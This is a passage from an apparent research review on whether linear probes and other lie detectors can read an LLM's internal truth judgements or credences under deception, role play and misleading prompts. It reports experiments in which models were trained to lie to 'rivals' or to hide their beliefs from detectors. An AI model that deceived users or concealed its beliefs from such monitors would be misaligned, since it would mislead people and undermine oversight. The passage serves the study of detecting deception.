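A reversed probe is the most striking evidence for a representation shift, but the reversal could also occur because the probe never measured truth. Jayabahu studied this in a game where a system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit correctly if the user claims to be an ally and report the opposite if the user claims to be a rival. The prompt assigns new letters to the two values on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

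On ally trials, the true bit always matches the answer the game requires. A probe trained on these trials to predict the truth therefore has the same states and labels as one trained to predict the required answer, so the two probes are identical. Testing on more ally trials cannot show whether the probe tracks the truth or the required answer.

On rival trials the labels are opposites, which fixes the relation between the probe's two scores. Take a random rival trial whose true bit is 1, with probe score s₁, and another whose true bit is 0, with score s₀. As a truth detector, the probe has

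AUROC(truth) = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀).

The required answer is 1 exactly when the true bit is 0. As a detector of the required answer, the same probe therefore has

AUROC(required answer) = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀).

Either one score is larger or the two are equal, so the three probabilities add up to 1, and so do the two AUROCs. A "truth probe" that scores 0.1 on rival trials is equally a required-answer probe that scores 0.9. The low score alone is not evidence that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

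Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards to play the game, after which it lied on every rival trial. At the last layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit across three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial, with the true bit as the label throughout, scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of separating the labels. It does show that a linear probe could still recover the true bit from the activations.

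The ambiguity does not always lead to a reversal. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B models given the same training always told rivals one fixed bit value, whatever the truth. Probes fitted on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials, well above chance. Even in the models with reversed probes, probes fitted at earlier layers ranked the true bit perfectly, though the ranking collapsed closer to the output. This matches the quirky models of Mallen and colleagues, where probes at late layers sometimes followed the model's answer rather than the truth.

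The most important limit is that the system prompt contained the bit, so the successful probe might have detected a copy of that input rather than something the model had worked out. Jayabahu therefore designed a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities under a stated rule. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was detecting the result of a computation. But no model in this version reliably lied to rivals while answering allies truthfully, so the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 has been shown only for a bit stated in the prompt.

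The recovered direction also had little influence on the answers. Adding it to the states of the reward-trained Gemma-2-9B made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested. In an instructed version of the model, the ally-fitted direction changed answers much more than the direction that ranked truth correctly did.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Whether some prompts appear to reverse a model's representation of truth can depend on whether researchers use one probe throughout or fit a new one for each prompt. Jayabahu compared both approaches on Llama-3.1-8B, using 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. With a single probe, fitted under a fifteenth wording and then frozen, the AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, and no prompt produced a reversal. When each prompt had its own probe, fitted on ally trials, the range was 0.080 to 1.000, so some wordings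 appeared to reverse the representation.

For one of the prompts, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. The model and activations were also identical, so the difference came entirely from the probes. Perfect accuracy on honest examples was therefore not enough to identify which probe would track the truth when the model lied.

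Freezing the probe does not always solve the problem. One direction was fitted on both allies and rivals, using prompts that stated the bit. It scored as low as 0.282 when the reward-trained model had to infer the bit, while probes refitted to the new task reached 1.000 by layer 24. A frozen probe can fail because the model now encodes the same information differently. Refitting can also mislead, since the new probe may pick up something else that correlates with the labels. If the two scores disagree, further tests are needed before treating either as a measure of the model's judgement.

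### Does the ambiguity explain the reversal in conversation?

The first experiment by Lampinen and colleagues fits this explanation closely. They fitted the original direction where the true answer was also the appropriate one, but on opposite day the appropriate answer was the false one. Refitting the direction removed that ambiguity, as the probe fitted on allies and rivals did in the secret-bit game. The later reversals therefore can't come from a probe that simply tracks whether an answer complies with a request to invert the facts.

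The refit didn't remove a second ambiguity, between what is true and what the character the model is playing takes to be true:

| Context | Answer that fits the conversation | View of the character |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked alone | True | True |
| Opposite day | False | True |
| Chakra questions after the chakra conversation | False | False |

Somebody playing opposite day still knows that the sun is larger than the Earth. In both fitting conditions, the true answer was therefore the one the speaker would privately accept, and the regression had no examples that separated the two. In the chakra conversation, the true answer differs from the one the character would accept. A direction that tracked the character's view would pass the opposite-day test but reverse in the chakra conversation, as the refitted direction did. It would not reverse on generic facts, because a character who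 claims to be a god can still agree that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum.

This account is an inference. The reversal also starts at a different depth than in the secret-bit game, where the probes ranked the truth correctly in the middle of the network and reversed later, which suggests that they picked up the coming answer. In Gemma 3 27B, the ranking on the topic questions was reversed from the first layers where factuality was decodable. The two studies used different tokens, before the answer in one and after it in the other, so the depths aren't strictly comparable. But if the direction does track a character's view, that view seems to shape the computation well before the model converts it into an answer.

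Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, test probes under role play more directly, using three models including Gemma 3 27B. They prompted the models to adopt 15 personas that reject established facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the hardest test, they put the persona's false answer and the default assistant's correct answer under the same persona prompt. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to rank the correct answer as more truthful.

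To test what those probes tracked, the researchers built three datasets in which truth conflicts with something that normally accompanies it. In the first, examples in the prompt made false answers more likely than true ones. In the second, a character privately held a false belief, with no instruction to express it. In the third, the prompt asked for an answer in square brackets, but a wrong sum appeared in square brackets and a correct one in round brackets. Every existing probe failed at least one test. The researchers then fitted a new linear probe to elementary facts and to examples in which answers conflicted with instructions. It passed all three tests and separated true from false answers best under the persona prompts.

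A linear direction can therefore still separate true from false statements during role play in Gemma, the model whose factuality direction reversed. This makes it less likely that the chakra conversation erased Gemma's knowledge, although a one-line persona prompt is a much milder intervention than a long conversation in which the model has already defended the false view. The new probe also shows that a direction can work during role play even if its training set included none. The opposite-day refit had a similar aim but did not produce a direction that worked in the conversations, and nobody has yet tested both probes on the same conversations.

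Under milder prompts, even an ordinary truth probe's scores may hardly change. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted Llama-3.3-70B to play historical figures such as Darwin, and it identified itself as the character every time they asked. They applied a frozen probe to two sets of statements that are false today. The historical figure would have believed the statements in one set, such as that light travels through an ether, and rejected those in the other. The first set scored higher than the second for all 15 characters, but only slightly, and its scores stayed below the range of true statements. The prompts also did not lower the scores of modern truths that the character's contemporaries rejected.

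Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's turn, so the low scores might reflect a model assessing someone else's claim. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because their results changed little when they put the statements in the model's own turn. Their experiment also differed from the chakra experiment in the model, the topics and the length of the role play. Long conversations may shift the representation more than a persona prompt, or the two probes may track different things.

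The missing measurement is a probe fitted within the conversation. Researchers could take several long role plays in which the character is wrong about some topics and right about others, label every answer by its truth, and fit a probe on all but one of the conversations. If the probe ranked the topic questions correctly in the remaining conversation, the truth would still be linearly available there, and the reversed direction would have been tracking something closer to the character's view. If the probe failed there despite working across the other conversations, the failure would be much better evidence that the prompt had changed the model's judgement.

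## Does an unbiased internal credence survive?

Saying that a judgement "survives" a misleading prompt can mean that someone with access to the model's internal states can still decode the correct answer, or that the model's internal scores still rank true claims above false ones. In the strongest sense, it means that the model's credence is unchanged, so a claim it held with 90% confidence on a neutral prompt still has 90% confidence on the misleading one. Most experiments on misled models measure accuracy or AUROC, which provide little evidence that credence is unchanged, because a probe could still rank true answers above false ones throughout a misleading conversation even if the model had become much less confident in them.

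### Same ranking, different confidence

Suppose a model's internal scores for two true claims and a false one are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 on a neutral prompt, and 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50 on a misleading one. Both true claims rank above the false one each time, so the AUROC is 1 under both prompts. The mean squared error, which compares each score with 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, rises fourfold:

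neutral: (0.1² + 0.3² + 0.2²) / 3 ≈ 0.05

misled: (0.4² + 0.45² + 0.5²) / 3 ≈ 0.20.

The misled scores are only slightly more accurate than scoring every claim 0.5, which would produce an error of 0.25. The change isn't a threshold offset either, because the three scores moved by about −1.8, −0.6 and +1.4 in log-odds, and no single constant can undo that. Someone who knew the neutral scores could rescale the misled ones to match them, but the model would still be using 0.60.

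Squared error is a suitable measure because it is a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster does best on average by reporting their actual credence. For a credence p and a report x, the expected error is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²,

which is lowest at x = p. With a credence of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected error of 0.21, and reporting 1 gives 0.30. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that economists can pay people by such a rule to make honesty worthwhile, but that a language model can't receive the money. They therefore propose looking for credences in the model's internal states.

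### A probe's probability is not yet a credence

Many probes output a number between 0 and 1. In an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann argued against interpreting that number as the model's confidence. They imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't the uncle's opinions, and he buys shares based on his own predictions.

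A probe plays the role of the forecaster, because fitting penalises the probe for bad probabilities and does not change the model. If a well-calibrated probe outputs 0.9, about 90% of statements that produce similar internal states are true. The model itself might treat all of those statements as certain, or might not represent confidence at all.

Another problem with contrast-consistent search is that its loss rewards extreme scores. A probe that gives 0.6 to a statement and 0.4 to its negation has a loss of 0.16, while one that gives 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. Fitting therefore pushes the scores towards 0 and 1 regardless of the model's confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann note that such a probe indicates, at best, which statements the model accepts.

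### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal representation counts as belief-like to the extent that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across topics and used by the model.

A credence is *accurate* if it scores well under a strictly proper scoring rule on questions whose answers the model should know. Probes do fairly well on simpler measures. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30b, an early open-weight model from Meta, and the probes correctly classified 69% to 97% of statements on topics left out of the probes' training data.

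Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 reasoning models to hide what they believe and used their written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities did far worse on these models than on ordinary prompted lies, where they had improved with model capability. A judge that read the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification favoured beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

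Accuracy is also hard to interpret when the prompt is misleading. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable, because anyone who controls its training data and prompts could trick it into terrible ones. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test. But if a misleading prompt lowers the score, the model's credence may have changed, or the probe may have stopped measuring it.

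*Coherence* requires credences to obey the laws of probability, so a claim and its negation should add up to 1. The LLaMA 30b probes failed this test. When trained only on affirmative statements, they were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts but 37–41% accurate on sets containing negated versions. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data raised the second figure only to 53–60%. However, Bao and colleagues found probes that handled negation in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

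A probe's scores for a statement and its negation can sum to 1 without measuring truth. When Levinstein and Herrmann fitted contrast-consistent search to statements and their negations, the last-layer scores averaged 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones. These averages sum almost exactly to 1, but the probe had only detected the word "not", and its accuracy was close to chance.

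Coherence could still help distinguish a bias from a change in credence. Suppose a model gives a claim a score of 0.70 and its negation 0.30, and a prompt adds 1 to the log-odds that the model calls any statement true. The claim rises to 0.86 and the negation to 0.54, so they sum to 1.40 instead of 1. A real increase in confidence in the claim would have lowered the negation's score. Rephrasing is another check, because a credence should stay the same when only the wording changes. Haller and colleagues found that true and false statements became harder to separate when the wording was unfamiliar, which counts against a fully coherent representation.

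*Uniformity* requires one decoding method to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a direction whose sign flips with the subject doesn't qualify, even if each sign works well for its own subjects. By that standard, the directions that reverse during a conversation are not a uniform record of credence, although a more complicated decoding method might find one.

*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. The uncle fails this test because he never acts on his nephew's or niece's reversed forecasts. For a credence, use must also vary with the degree of confidence. A model with a credence of 0.9 should hedge less, and accept worse odds on a bet, than one with a credence of 0.6. Flipping an answer by pushing on a direction shows that the direction affects the answer, but not that the model treats intermediate values as intermediate confidence.

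Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four standards with linear probes on the residual stream and on individual attention heads. In large models, the probes separated true from false statements well, and steering along their directions reliably changed behaviour. Training on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects. Coherence, the standard most directly relevant to degrees of confidence, was only moderate. The results are stronger evidence that these models have something like beliefs than that they have precise credences. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, similarly argue on philosophical grounds that language models plausibly have credences but that the evidence is inconclusive.

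### When a shift is not a bias

A representation could meet all four standards and still change with the prompt. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how beliefs should change within a conversation, but the usual Bayesian rule is

P₁(A) = P₀(A | E),

where E is everything learned in between. A score that stayed at 0.9 after a reliable report against the claim would be a sign of stubbornness. An unbiased credence is therefore one that moves by the right amount, which for an irrelevant name or a reordering of the options is zero.

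### Unbiased compared with what?

Measuring how much a prompt biases a model's internal credence requires a baseline, but every internal state comes from some prompt. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no clever prompt can remove this dependence, because a model can base its response on anything the prompt includes or leaves out. Experiments on people face the same difficulty. When psychologists found that the framing of a choice changes what people choose, economists replied that participants may have treated the framing itself as information.

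A model's answers can be biased even on a bare question. The question still has a format, and Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" to every logic problem without any misleading text. The bare question is the obvious reference because it is easy to reproduce, contains no deliberate pressure and resembles what many users type, but treating the model's state there as neutral would build its bias toward "YES" into the baseline.

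Asking the question again on its own after the misleading text doesn't solve the problem either. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates why with a guessing game. The user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then asks for the number several turns later. If the model always picks its highest-scoring token until that last question, its state before the question is identical in every replay. If random sampling of the final reply then gives 7 in one game and 3 in another, the model can't have already chosen a different number in each game. The final question also adds tokens and creates a new state. Asking a misled model what it really thinks may likewise produce a new judgement instead of uncovering the old one. A probe on the earlier state avoids this, but what it finds must still meet the standards for a credence.

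Averaging over many prompts reduces the influence of any single wording. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) treats each rewording of a prompt as a possible world and uses the consistency of a model's answers across them as a measure of credibility. But someone has to decide which rewordings preserve the question's meaning. Adding a wrong opinion to the prompt may or may not preserve it, and whether that opinion should affect the answer is the point in dispute.

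The average also hides how much the scores vary across prompts. A model that gives a claim 0.9 under half the prompts and 0.1 under the other half has the same average as one that always gives 0.5. The result depends on the scale too. Scores of 0.99 and 0.50 average about 0.75 as probabilities, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 0.91. If most of the chosen wordings bias the scores in the same direction, the average will also be biased.

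A more ambitious approach looks for a component of the internal state that stays the same under every prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers a formula that suggests what it might be. For a concept c, an alternative c′ and a prompt x,

log-odds of c given x = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)].

The first term is the model's prior belief and the second is the evidence from the prompt. In the earlier example, a fall from 0.9 to 0.60 takes the odds from 9 to 1 to 1.5 to 1. The prompt would then have multiplied the odds by one sixth, and the prior of 0.9 would still be present inside the model.

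However, anyone can divide the misled odds by the neutral odds and call the result evidence, whether or not the misled run still contains the prior. The paper also applies the formula to a model's behaviour, with concepts such as a persona, so the prior need not be a stored belief about a fact. Researchers would have to find a component for the prior and show that it varies between claims with the model's confidence but stays fixed across prompts. Even then, it would be the model's starting credence, because its current credence would change with evidence.

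### One credence, several or a range

The persona experiments of von Klinski and colleagues suggest that a model may have no single credence to find. A reader commenting on *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, the short online version of the 2023 paper, suggested that features that behave like beliefs might do so only under a certain style of prompt. A model would then have one credence as a science teacher and another as a flat-earther, and calling the teacher's credence the real one would express a preference about how the model should behave.

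The best evidence for a single underlying belief comes from behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred one hidden value for each case from a model's responses to 16 prompts, which asked for different kinds of output or decision. For the most capable models, this value reconstructed the responses with AUROCs above 0.90. The probabilities that the models stated in words measured it relatively well. These results make it less likely that each question format elicits its own unrelated opinion.

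It is weaker evidence about misleading prompts, since asking for a decision instead of a probability is different from asserting something false. A prompt that made a model more cautious about every case could also leave the order of its responses unchanged, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that the level of confidence stayed the same.

A range of probabilities is a middle option between attributing one credence to a model and attributing many. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) attaches several small trained add-ons to the same frozen model and uses their different predictions to set lower and upper bounds on each answer's probability. The system commits to an answer only if no probabilities within those bounds would favor another answer. If answer A lies between 0.55 and 0.80 and answer B between 0.10 and 0.30, it chooses A. If B's upper bound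 were 0.60, it would return both.

The same idea could describe a model whose score for a claim varies from 0.6 to 0.9 across harmless rewordings (the paper's own ranges come from different add-ons, not different prompts). A misleading prompt that lowered the score to 0.3 would move it outside the normal range, whichever point in that range was the true credence. This gives up the idea of an unbiased number but keeps a usable test for bias. Comparing the misleading prompt with a matched control is a similar test. Both measure a difference between prompts, so neither requires an absolutely neutral prompt.

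### How strongly the right answer dominates

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) provide one of the few graded measurements of this kind in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They asked models factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, and sometimes first asserted a wrong answer, such as New York. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the assertion, and let the model reason in writing before answering.

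At each point in the reasoning, the researchers copied internal states into a separate run of the same model, replacing the state for "x" in the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x". A state counted as encoding an answer, such as Paris, if the resulting text mentioned it. *Belief dominance* is the share of layers and positions that encode a given answer, counting only positions where at least one of the two answers appeared. The table gives the right answer's dominance minus the wrong answer's, as a median over 300 questions.

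| Added before the question | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Neutral mention of the wrong answer | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Wrong answer, credited to an anonymous Reddit post | 0.27 | −0.22 |
| Wrong answer, simply asserted | 0.21 | −0.35 |
| Wrong answer, credited to Encyclopedia Britannica | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| Assertion, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | 0.26 | −0.01 |
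| Assertion, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | 0.12 | −0.49 |

The assertion lowered the measure from 0.61 to 0.21 in Llama and from 0.45 to −0.35 in Gemma, so the wrong answer became dominant in Gemma. Merely mentioning the wrong name, as in "New York is a city", accounts for about 30% of the drop in Llama and 14% in Gemma. The rest depends on presenting the wrong answer as the answer.

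Both models moved further for Britannica than for Reddit, as we would expect if they were responding reasonably to evidence. But relative to the neutral mention, the anonymous Reddit post had about three quarters of Britannica's effect in both models, and an observer who knew the capital of France should hardly respond to such a post. If the measure tracks anything close to confidence, most of the shift therefore looks more like a bias than an update on evidence.

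There are good reasons to doubt that an unbiased internal credence survives. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation that guides the response, which need not be what the model holds true. For example, a model that writes several sentences explaining why New York is wrong will have states that encode New York. The two dominance scores also need not sum to 1, so a difference of 0.21 doesn't correspond to any probability.

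There is stronger evidence that the models use the states this measure identifies. Adding a state that encoded the unchosen answer moved the final logit margin in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases in these two models, against 50% by chance. When a model answered wrongly, the wrong answer had usually dominated its reasoning too, and by a wider margin than the right answer did when the model answered correctly. These runs therefore don't fit the idea that a model firmly believes the right answer while giving a wrong one. But the measurement covers the reasoning that leads up to the reply, so the model could have made a judgement before it began to write.

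*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) criticises a different use of the same measure. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had sorted the dominance scores into low, middle and high, and found that models could predict the category better than chance from labelled examples. They took this as evidence that models monitor their own beliefs. Singh and colleagues trained linear probes on the input embeddings of just two names per question, such as "France" and "Rome". These embeddings contain nothing from the rest of the prompt.

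| Category predicted (chance is about 33%) | Llama itself | Probe on two names | Gemma itself | Probe on two names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance of the right answer | 46% | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Dominance of the wrong answer | 54% | 55% | 42% | 50% |

The probes matched or beat the models, so a model could succeed at this task without access to its internal states. The researchers suspect that simple properties of the names, such as how common they are, explain the result.

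This doesn't explain the drop after an assertion, since a neutral sentence can contain the same names as a false assertion, and the measure fell much further after the assertion. The critique matters more for comparisons between questions. If one fact scores 0.8 and another 0.3 partly because of how common the names are, the scores don't measure the model's confidence in the two facts on the same scale. An accuracy of 50% to 57% leaves much of the variation unexplained, so the names are probably not the only cause.

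### Stable states and stable confidence

*Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (2026) examines whether the internal state behind an answer remains stable when the prompt changes. Shi, Li and colleagues tested 16 models on 4,411 facts and mathematical problems, using 76,766 queries that changed the phrasing, format, context or language but not the correct answer. For each item, they compared the average state just before the answer with the state for the original question.

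Much of the movement was the same for every item. The team fitted one transformation for each type of change, allowing it to shift, rotate and rescale all the states together. This removed 93.2% to 95.8% of the squared movement. They divided what was left by the typical distance between two items of the same kind, which gives a drift d, and defined stability as

1 / (1 + d),

after combining the values of d across types of change and late layers. A stability of 0.5 means that an item has drifted as far as the usual distance between two different facts. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.41 on factual questions, so its states typically drifted further than that, and Llama 3 70B averaged 0.64.

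Stability predicts whether a model will keep answering correctly across variants of a question. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first answered a question correctly, it also answered later variants correctly 83.8% of the time if the question was stable and 66.3% of the time if it was not. This is a fair prediction because the researchers excluded the type of variant being tested when they calculated stability. Larger models weren't always more stable. From the 14B to the 32B version of Qwen2.5, average accuracy rose from 78% to 81%, while stability fell from 0.55 to 0.48.

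The late states also affect the answers. When the team copied the state from the original question into a variant in the last quarter of the network, the model recovered the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the state came from a different item of the same kind. The stable part therefore includes information about the particular item. This result is better evidence of persistence than a probe that decodes the answer.

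But the distance from the original state doesn't show whether the model became more confident, less confident or neither, so a stable state doesn't establish a stable credence. A firmly held mistake could also be stable. The correction for shared movement adds to the problem because it can hide changes in confidence. If a prompt lowered the model's confidence in every claim equally, the correction could remove that shift, and every item would still look stable. Correcting for shared rescaling could similarly hide the effect of a prompt that pulled all the scores towards 0.5, much as in the example where 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 became 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50.

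The stability scores also depend on the choice of baseline. When Shi and colleagues replaced the original question with a rephrased or reformatted version as the reference, the new scores for individual items had rank correlations of only 0.77 and 0.71 with the old ones. Some items that had looked stable no longer did, even though the model and the questions were the same. None of these variants was designed to push the model towards a wrong answer, so the study does not measure how far a false assertion would move the same items.
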